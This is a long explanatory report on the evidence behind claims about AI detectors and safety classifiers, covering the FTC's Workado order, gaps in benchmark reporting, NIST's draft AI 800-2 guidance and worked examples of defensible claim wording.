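| 98.3% | Accuracy on academic text |
| 74.5% | Best accuracy on non-academic text, with human and AI writing mixed |
| 53.2% | Detection rate on AI-written non-academic text |

The FTC also dropped a qualification when it announced the case in April 2025. Its press release gave 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" in independent testing, and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53% is the detection rate, and the testers, though independent of Workado, were the students who had made the model.

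A teacher deciding whether to use the detector needs its false alarm rate to judge the risk of accusing honest students, but can't get it from either the 98% or the 53%. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from one test in which half the texts were AI-written, the detector correctly passed about 96% of the human texts (2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8) and wrongly flagged about 4%, compared with half for a coin toss.

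In the complaint, the FTC had limited its coin-toss comparison to AI-written text. The 53% in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) also refers only to AI-written text. The case against Workado doesn't depend on the slip, because 74.5% is also far below 98%.

Critics of exaggerated claims can make similar mistakes. In its comment on the case, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025) cited the Epic sepsis model as another example of an inflated claim, comparing an advertised accuracy of 76–83% with 63% in a later study. These figures appear to be AUCs rather than accuracy rates.

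### The settlement and the evidence it demands

After a public comment period, the FTC voted 3–0 to approve the final order, which it issued on August 21, 2025. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. Workado settled through a consent order without admitting or denying the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The order still has the force of law for Workado's future conduct. It lasts at least 20 years, and each violation may cost up to $53,088. Other vendors aren't bound by the order, but they can learn from it what evidence the FTC expects.

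Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado can make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims aren't misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. That means tests, research or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have gathered and assessed the evidence objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must be good enough, recent enough and sufficient in quantity to show that the claim is true, after accounting for any relevant evidence against it. Workado must meet this standard when it first makes a claim and whenever it repeats it.

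CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* interprets the FTC's order as requiring Workado to test again every time it repeats a claim. The order's wording is less strict, so a test from last month may still be recent enough. But a test on ChatGPT's writing from 2023 would be weak evidence for a claim about the models people use now.

Workado must also keep records that would let an expert check the tests. These include the data, the reasons for choosing each metric, the proportions of human and AI text, and the steps taken to keep training data out of the test. They also include statistical analyses such as confusion matrices, which are tables of right and wrong verdicts like the one for classifier A. Workado must record why it thinks the test data suit the expected uses. This requirement addresses the main fault in this case, since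 research abstracts are an odd choice for testing a marketing tool. Workado must also keep evidence that contradicts its claims, including customer complaints.

The FTC's order against Workado sets no minimum accuracy. Workado could sell a detector that is right only 60% of the time if it advertised that figure fairly and had evidence for it. EPIC asked the FTC to require independent testing, arguing that the average consumer has no way to check a company's accuracy claims. The FTC replied that a company's evidence can include such testing, but declined to require it.

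Customers may never see the evidence behind a claim. In its May 2025 analysis, the FTC described a requirement that Workado post a statement about its supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order does not include that requirement, although one of its provisions still refers to it.

### Context missing from published results

Workado left out context that the students had published. Many benchmark results lack such context even before a vendor repeats them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,843 results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks and built a tool that displays each result with a note of what is missing. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

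| Missing detail | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Maximum length of the model's output | 95.6% |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | 93.9% |
| Plan and limits for the test (AI agents only) | 100% |

Developers gave even less detail than outside evaluators. The collection had results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In those results, the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none.

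Readers can rarely check one report against another, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where different organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Developers were the only source 0.8% of the time for safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks.

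Background information on the benchmarks was also scarce. The median benchmark had three of the 28 fields that the researchers looked for (10.7%). This figure probably understates the documentation that exists. The tool takes much of its background information from automatically generated benchmark cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. A field may therefore be empty even if the benchmark's creators published the information. Similarly, a missing temperature may appear in a paper outside the collection. The study is better evidence of what readers can find in one place than of everything developers have disclosed.

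The study's short list of basic settings also omits the ones that matter most for a safety classifier. An evaluator could pass the check by stating A's temperature and maximum output length, without mentioning its threshold or the policy behind the labels.

### Whether readers use model cards and disclaimers

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether readers notice disclaimers or act on them, but more is known about how often developers write them. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, using data from October 2022. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Disclaimers appeared in 11.6% of the limitations sections, or about 2% of all cards. Among the 100 most downloaded models, about 35 cards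 had one.

Model cards have since become more common but are usually short. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, with a median length of about 238 words. A developer would struggle to describe a classifier's test data, policy, threshold and error rates in that space.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, added them in two batches, and compared downloads with those of 92 similar models. In the batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 48%. In the batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch.

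Even a clear increase in downloads wouldn't show that people had read the limitations. A good warning should persuade some readers not to download a model, so downloads are a poor measure of whether warnings work. A more useful experiment would give groups of deployers the same results for classifier A, with different caveats for each group, and compare how many in each group chose to use it.

Interviews offer some hints about how people use documentation and benchmarks. One participant in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that some people read documentation only when they run into a problem, and wondered how many would read a whole card beforehand. *More than Marketing?* (2024), which is based on interviews with practitioners, concludes that most benchmarks provide limited information for deployment decisions.

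Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work on AI evaluation, engineering or policy. The policy specialists said that policymakers have little time to piece together technical details and need clear takeaways. The default view of their tool therefore uses plain sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", and gives each benchmark's main caveat. The interviewees generally liked the tool, but the researchers have not yet systematically tested how well it works for readers.

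### What report writers stand to gain

Developers want their classifiers to look good, and they choose the tests. They can exaggerate without lying by picking a favourable dataset or threshold and leaving out a poor result. Vendors who resell someone else's model have similar reasons to be selective. Workado could have found the 74.5% figure as easily as the 98.3% figure, but the lower one would have been much less useful in advertising.

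Benchmark developers want people to use their benchmarks, and a promise to identify the best products attracts more attention than a list of error rates. Some also sell a product that their benchmark ranks. *CircleGuardBench*, created by the company White Circle, tests guard models on 17 categories of harm, disguised harmful requests and harmless requests. White Circle says that the benchmark shows "which models are truly ready for production" and that very few are. It released the rankings alongside two of its own models, which it says outperform ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all the key metrics.

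White Circle chose the categories, the test items and the formula for the overall score while it had products to sell. Its models may still be better, and buyers need to know about speed and disguised requests as well as accuracy. The formula multiplies several F1 scores together and then reduces the result for slow models. A perfect model that takes too long can score at most 0.7. The fastest model would beat it with an F1 of 0.9 on each of three tests, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, assuming no deduction for processing errors. That trade-off might suit a live chatbot, but not a forum that checks posts overnight.

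White Circle also used three language models to judge the responses in its dataset and removed those the models disagreed on. This makes the labels cleaner but probably removes many borderline cases, which a deployer's classifier would still have to judge. The overall score can't show that a classifier is ready for a particular service, because it doesn't account for how common harm is there or how serious each kind of error would be.

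Paid outside testers have less reason to favour a particular product, but they want more work, so a laboratory that depends on vendors for its income may hesitate to publish a damaging result. A red team that earns a bonus for each successful attack may instead count doubtful cases as successes. Outside testing therefore helps most when the testers' pay doesn't depend on the result and the client can't suppress it. NIST's face recognition tests come close to this, since developers can't withdraw after seeing a bad score.

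Public bodies have incentives too. The FTC had no detector to sell, but 53% made its case sound stronger than 74.5% would have.

### Blame after a disclaimer or a recommendation

A disclaimer can let a developer benefit from an impressive score while the deployer takes the blame for relying on it. A small forum told to "test before use" may be unable to run a test, so the warning formally meets the developer's obligation without helping the forum choose a classifier. General warnings such as "results may vary" are the worst kind, because they require nothing of the developer and apply to every product.

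A specific disclaimer is more useful than a general one. The phone-agent benchmark's disclaimer, for example, comes with results that separate safe actions from failures to do anything useful. With a note that the Workado model's 98.3% applied only to research abstracts, marketers would have known that the figure didn't cover their kind of text.

When OpenAI released a detector of AI-written text in January 2023, it was open about the tool's weaknesses. It reported that the detector caught 26% of AI-written texts in a test and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones, and it warned against using the tool as the main basis for a decision. A teacher could have worked out from these figures that if 1 essay in 10 was AI-written, about three-quarters of the flagged essays would be by honest students. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy. OpenAI had given users fair warning,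 but the detector was still not accurate enough to support an accusation of cheating.

The case against recommendations is that readers may remember the advice and forget its conditions. Classifier B's vendor, for example, could shorten the earlier conditional recommendation to "recommended by independent evaluators". A service where 1 message in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm might then buy B, whose errors would be about 55% worse in total than A's. Official approval carries a similar risk, even though Ofcom says UK accreditation is not an endorsement.

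But evaluators can't prevent false assurance just by declining to make recommendations. The students only reported a measurement, 98.3%, and Workado still used it in a misleading advertisement. A written recommendation at least commits the evaluator to reasons that others can challenge.

The FTC brought its case against the company that overstated the result, not the students who had published separate results for each kind of text. That division of responsibility seems fair. Evaluators should answer for mistakes in their tests and for conditions they fail to report, and vendors should answer for claims that go beyond the conditions tested. Deployers should answer for ignoring clear limits, but it would be unfair to blame a small forum for skipping a test it had no means to run.

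Holding a vendor responsible afterwards may do little for the people who relied on its claim. The order against Workado came 14 months after the advertisements stopped. It requires the company to email its subscribers about the settlement, but not to refund them.

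## How to word the claims in a report

A vendor can drop a qualification more easily when it is in a separate paragraph than when it is part of the claim. For example, Classifier A's evaluator can write that A "flagged 900 of 1,000 forum messages that two reviewers had labelled harmful". This is harder to misuse than "90% effective" with a list of limitations in an appendix.

### NIST's call for qualified claims

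NIST released AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, on January 30, 2026. The guidance is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, but NIST also wants to help people who buy AI systems and read the reports, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The last of the draft's nine practices, Practice 3.3, is "Report Qualified Claims". According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, evaluators should give confidence intervals or standard errors and shouldn't generalise a result beyond the scope they intended for the test.

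The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they begin, because the definition "bounds the scope of the claims" they can make later. They should also record whether a benchmark measures the target directly or is only a proxy for it. If A's test items are labeled according to one forum's policy, the test directly measures how well A enforces that policy. For a forum with different rules, the test is only a proxy, and the evaluator has to explain why good results under one policy should mean good results under the other.

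Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks evaluators to say whether a person will check the system's work. An AI agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist someone but not to act alone. Similarly, a classifier may be good enough to flag messages for a moderator but not to block them automatically. The Princeton researchers also warn against treating a single run as proof of reliable performance.

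The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that Practice 3.3 is aimed at technical readers, although insurers and regulators increasingly use the results too. It sensibly suggests translating statistics into plain statements of risk, though The Box Commons promotes credentials for AI agents and so has an interest in wider uses of test results. For A, the statement could be "If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, moderators will read about 11 harmless messages for every harmful one."

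The comment period ended on March 31. The International Network was still citing the January draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. NIST has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of test. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI systems help their users, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

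### Details that belong with a score

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Much of its checklist would also suit a report on a safety classifier, including the exact version tested, the number of items, the scoring method, how often human graders agreed, the safeguards active during the test, and the uncertainty of the results. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a bad test could still meet it in full.

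McCaslin and colleagues also ask evaluators to state what result would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they decided this in advance. The evaluator of classifier A might write before the test that a false alarm rate above 2% would make A unsuitable. A's interval of 0.5% to 1.8% would then support a pass, and nobody could suspect the evaluator of choosing 2% to fit the result. The checklist has an entry for notable disagreements about what the results mean, and most reports leave these disagreements out.

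Readers can miss a change to a benchmark when a report still uses its familiar name. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, it turned the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, and OpenAI disclosed it, but a reader who compared o3's score with an older ProtocolQA score would be comparing results from two different tests. An evaluator who removes ambiguous items from a public set of harmful prompts should therefore say so wherever the report names the set.

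Medical researchers have used a checklist called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) since 2003, and the 2015 version has 30 items. It fits safety classifiers closely, since a diagnostic test also sorts cases into positive and negative. Researchers who follow STARD report the full table of right and wrong results, as in A's table, and how severe the disease was among the patients. For a classifier, the equivalent of severity is the mix of blatant and veiled harm. Three other items deal with weaknesses that a table of results can't reveal:

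- **The cut-off.** Researchers state whether they chose it before seeing the results. An evaluator who tries twenty thresholds on the 2,000 test items and reports the best one will make A look better than it is.
- **Blinding.** Researchers state whether the people who decided which patients were ill knew the test result. Reviewers who can see A's flags may follow them when they label difficult messages, which would raise A's score.
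- **The intended role.** A new medical test may replace an old one, select patients for it, or follow it. A might similarly replace a filter, pick out messages for a slower classifier, or check what another filter lets through, and each role needs a different test.

Software can keep some of these details attached to a score. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library stores the source and test settings of every score and can record contamination. The documentation's example entry lists an F1 of 0.91 for a guard from the company deepset on a set of prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions. The entry includes a note that deepset trained the guard on that dataset. Without the note, a buyer might expect similar results on new attacks.

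The library prints a missing score as a dash, never as 0, so nobody mistakes an untested guard for a useless one. But the example entry doesn't give the number of test items or a margin of error, so a buyer would have to find those in the original source.

Some details are unsafe to publish. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to share methods of getting past safeguards only with trusted parties, such as the developer or a government institute. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body read the withheld material and contribute a statement to the report.

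ISED also recommends keeping part of a test set private, because developers may train later models on whatever is public. The evaluator can then report results for the two parts separately. If A caught 95% of the public items and only 75% of comparable private ones, contamination would be a likely reason. ISED also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, so A's evaluator should state in the report who paid for it.

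### Six claims of increasing strength

The examples in the table use classifier A's original results with some invented details. Two reviewers labelled messages from the archive of an English-language forum under version 3 of its policy. The evaluator then drew 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages at random and ran version 1.2 of A on them at a threshold of 0.5. The evaluator also ran the same messages through classifier B, which caught 70% of harmful messages with a false alarm rate of 0.1% in the earlier example. The results in the fourth row come from an invented silent trial.

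| Claim about | Evidence needed | Defensible sentence | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| These items | Correct counts, a stated policy, version and threshold | "A 1.2 flagged 900 of 1,000 messages that reviewers had labelled harmful, and 10 of 1,000 labelled harmless." | "A catches 90% of harmful content." |
| Similar items | A random sample from a stated source, and intervals | "A would probably catch 88% to 92% of harmful messages in this archive and flag 0.5% to 1.8% of harmless ones." | "A's false alarm rate is 1%." |
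| Two classifiers | The same items and labels for both, both error rates, and a count of the items on which they differ | "A caught 900 harmful messages and B 700, but A raised 10 false alarms and B only 1." | "A outperforms B." |
| A named deployer's traffic | A random sample of that traffic, labelled under the deployer's policy | "In a trial on this forum in May, 40 of 500 randomly chosen flags were correct, so A's precision was probably between 6% and 11%." | "A will catch 90% of the harm on this forum." |
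| What some deployers should do | All of the above, plus prevalence, costs, alternatives and what follows a flag | "A is a better choice than B or no filter for forums that meet the following conditions." | "Forums should use A." |
| What every deployer should do | Proof that A is the best option for any plausible traffic, policy and costs | None, because B is better for some services and no filter is better for others. | "A is ready for production." |

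The fourth sentence gives a figure for precision but not for detection, because staff in this example labelled only flagged messages. An evaluator who must omit a figure should say so and not substitute the rate from the original test. Few vendors can obtain this evidence without the deployer's help. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework may make it easier for deployers to gather it themselves. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework as a four-stage way for organisations to build tests around their own objectives.

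Comparing models by their intervals needs particular care. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, so the 95% interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%. If another model answers 87 correctly, the intervals overlap, and ISED says there might be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. That is right for these two models, but checking for overlap is a poor general rule when both models took the same test.

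Suppose classifier A catches 900 of 1,000 harmful items and classifier B catches 920. Their intervals overlap (88% to 92% and 90% to 94%), but they disagree on only 24 items, and B is right on 22 of those. Two equally good classifiers would split 24 disagreements that unevenly less than once in 10,000 tests, so the evaluator can say that B detects more harm of this kind. Readers can check this claim if the report includes the number of disagreements.

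The verb in a claim also matters, because a classifier "flags" harmful messages, and whether it "blocks" or "prevents" them depends on the rest of the system. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models Scale tested usually answered a question even when they had recognised it as potentially dangerous. A report that gave only how often the models recognised danger, under the heading "protection", would mislead its readers.

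### An abstract before and after

A's maker might publish this invented abstract:

> Classifier A is a state-of-the-art filter for harmful content. In comprehensive testing, it was 94.5% accurate and ready for production. It outperformed a leading rival and protects users from nine in ten harmful messages.

The evidence in the table would support this version:

> Version 1.2 of classifier A flagged 900 of 1,000 English forum messages that two reviewers had labelled harmful under the forum's policy (90%; 95% interval 88% to 92%). It also flagged 10 of 1,000 messages they had labelled harmless (1%; 95% interval 0.5% to 1.8%). The evaluators set the threshold before the test. On the same messages, classifier B flagged 700 harmful messages and 1 harmless one. The evaluators recommend A over both B and no filter for similar forums where at least 1 message in 100 is harmful, a missed harmful message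 is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm, and moderators check every flag. Each forum should first confirm A's error rates on its own messages. The evaluators did not test other languages or deliberate attempts to evade A. A's maker paid for the test.

Each change has a reason:

- **"State-of-the-art"** is gone, because the evaluators compared A with only one other classifier.
- **"Comprehensive testing"** has become a description of the messages, the reviewers and the policy, from which readers can judge how comprehensive the test was.
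- **"94.5% accurate"** has become two error rates, because accuracy depends on how common harm is and counts every error equally.
- **"Ready for production"** has become a recommendation with conditions that a forum can check.
- **"Outperformed a leading rival"** has become a pair of counts for B. A was more accurate on this test, at 94.5% to B's 85%, but B raised a tenth as many false alarms and suits some services better.
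- **"Protects users from nine in ten harmful messages"** has become "flagged", because the test didn't measure what happened to a message afterwards.

The last three sentences are new. They give readers a way to confirm the result, name the main gaps in the test and disclose the evaluators' possible bias.

The figure of 15 in the recommendation includes a safety margin. On the measured rates, A is the best of the three options at this prevalence once a miss is about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If the true rates of both classifiers were at the ends of their intervals least favourable to A, a miss would have to be about 12 times as bad. The advice holds in either case with a condition of 15, so readers don't have to work out how the intervals affect it. A forum could also use the rates to plan its staffing. If exactly 1 message in 100 is harmful, A flags about 190 of every 10,000 messages,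 and nearly half of those flags are correct.

The new abstract is several times as long as the old one, and a vendor will want something shorter. The evaluators can write a one-sentence summary and ask the vendor to use it unchanged. For A, it might be, "In a test on one English-language forum, A caught 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones." NIST already does something similar when it lets developers use their face recognition results if they add NIST's sentence about endorsement.

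### Poor scores and advice against a use

Evaluators can also overstate a classifier's weaknesses. A low score may come from the test and not the classifier, because the evaluator may have set the threshold too high, applied a policy the classifier wasn't built for, or written poor instructions for a model that reads the policy before it judges. For example, Aegis-Guard-D's detection rate rose from 43.5% to 75.4% at a looser threshold, so an evaluator who saw only the first figure could have dismissed the classifier too soon. A report could fairly say that it "caught 43.5% at a 1% false alarm rate", but not that it "fails to detect harm".

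A poor score also does not show that a classifier is useless as one layer among several. Suppose classifier C catches only 300 of the 1,000 harmful messages in a million messages, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Few deployers would want it as their only filter. But a deployer who already uses A, which misses 100 of the harmful messages, needs to know how many of those C would catch.

If C catches 60 of the harmful messages A misses, it is worth adding when a miss is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm, even if none of C's 999 false alarms duplicates one of A's. If it catches only 3, a miss has to be about 333 times as bad. C's overall detection rate is 30% in both cases. An evaluator who hasn't tested the two together should write that C "caught 30% of harmful messages on its own" and that its value alongside other filters is unknown.

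Claims that a problem is absent need as much evidence as other claims. Suppose A catches 45 of 50 harmful messages in Spanish, the same 90% as in English. The interval for the Spanish rate runs from 79% to 96%, so the result doesn't show that A works equally well in both languages. The evaluator can say that the catch rate was no lower in Spanish in this test, but should add that the test was too small to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points.

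A report should advise against a use if the evaluator finds a fault that would harm every deployer with that use, such as frequent false alarms on messages that mention being gay. It should also advise against a use if the classifier would be a bad choice even if its true error rates were at the favourable ends of their intervals.

On a service where 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, A's measured rates make it worse than no filter unless a miss is at least 111 times as bad as a false alarm. Even at the favourable ends of both intervals, the figure is about 59. The evaluator can therefore write: "Do not use A to block messages automatically where 1 message in 10,000 or fewer is harmful and a miss is less than 50 times as bad as a false alarm." A could still be useful on a service that only sends flags to a moderator, because false alarms do much less harm there.

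Sometimes the evidence doesn't support advice for or against a use. If a classifier is better than no filter at one end of its uncertainty interval and worse at the other, the evaluator should say that the test can't show which is better and estimate how many more test items would be needed to find out. Calling the classifier "promising" or "not yet ready" would suggest an answer that the evaluator doesn't have.

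### When a claim lapses

The Box Commons criticised NIST's draft for treating evaluation as a single event and giving no guidance on what should trigger a new one. An evaluator can address this by listing in the report the changes after which each claim would no longer apply.

| Change | Claims that lapse | How to renew them |
|---|---|---|
| A's maker releases a new version, or updates a model that A relies on | Every claim about A as now sold | Rerun the original test, then check a sample of live traffic. |
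| The deployer moves the threshold | Both error rates and any recommendation | Recalculate from stored scores. |
| The deployer rewrites its policy | Claims about that deployer's traffic and any recommendation | Relabel the items. If A reads the policy, run it again too. |
| A new group of users arrives, or the service adds a language or product | Claims about that deployer's traffic and any recommendation | Label a new sample of messages. |
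| People learn a way around A | Claims about live traffic and any recommendation | Test A against the new method. |
| A better or cheaper classifier appears | The recommendation, but not A's error rates | Run both classifiers on the same items. |

Some of these changes are hard to notice. A vendor that offers A as an online service may update it without changing its name, so the evaluator should give the dates of the test as well as the version. Labels can also become outdated, as in ISED's example of a question asking who the current prime minister of Canada is. A word that was harmless when reviewers labelled A's test items may since have become an insult, and A's old score would not reflect this.

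A recommendation should have an expiry date even if none of the listed changes occurs because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* reports, organisations have difficulty detecting a gradual decline in performance. Six months might suit a forum whose users and topics change quickly, though nobody seems to have established how long such results usually stay valid.

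Numerical limits are easier to check than general warnings about change. The recommendation in the rewritten abstract applies only when at least 1 message in 100 is harmful. If a miss is 15 times as bad as a false alarm, then at the measured rates B is better than A when fewer than about 1 message in 330 is harmful, and having no filter is better than A when fewer than about 1 in 1,350 is. A forum that labels a random sample of its messages every few months can compare its share of harmful messages with these limits and reconsider A before A does more harm than good.
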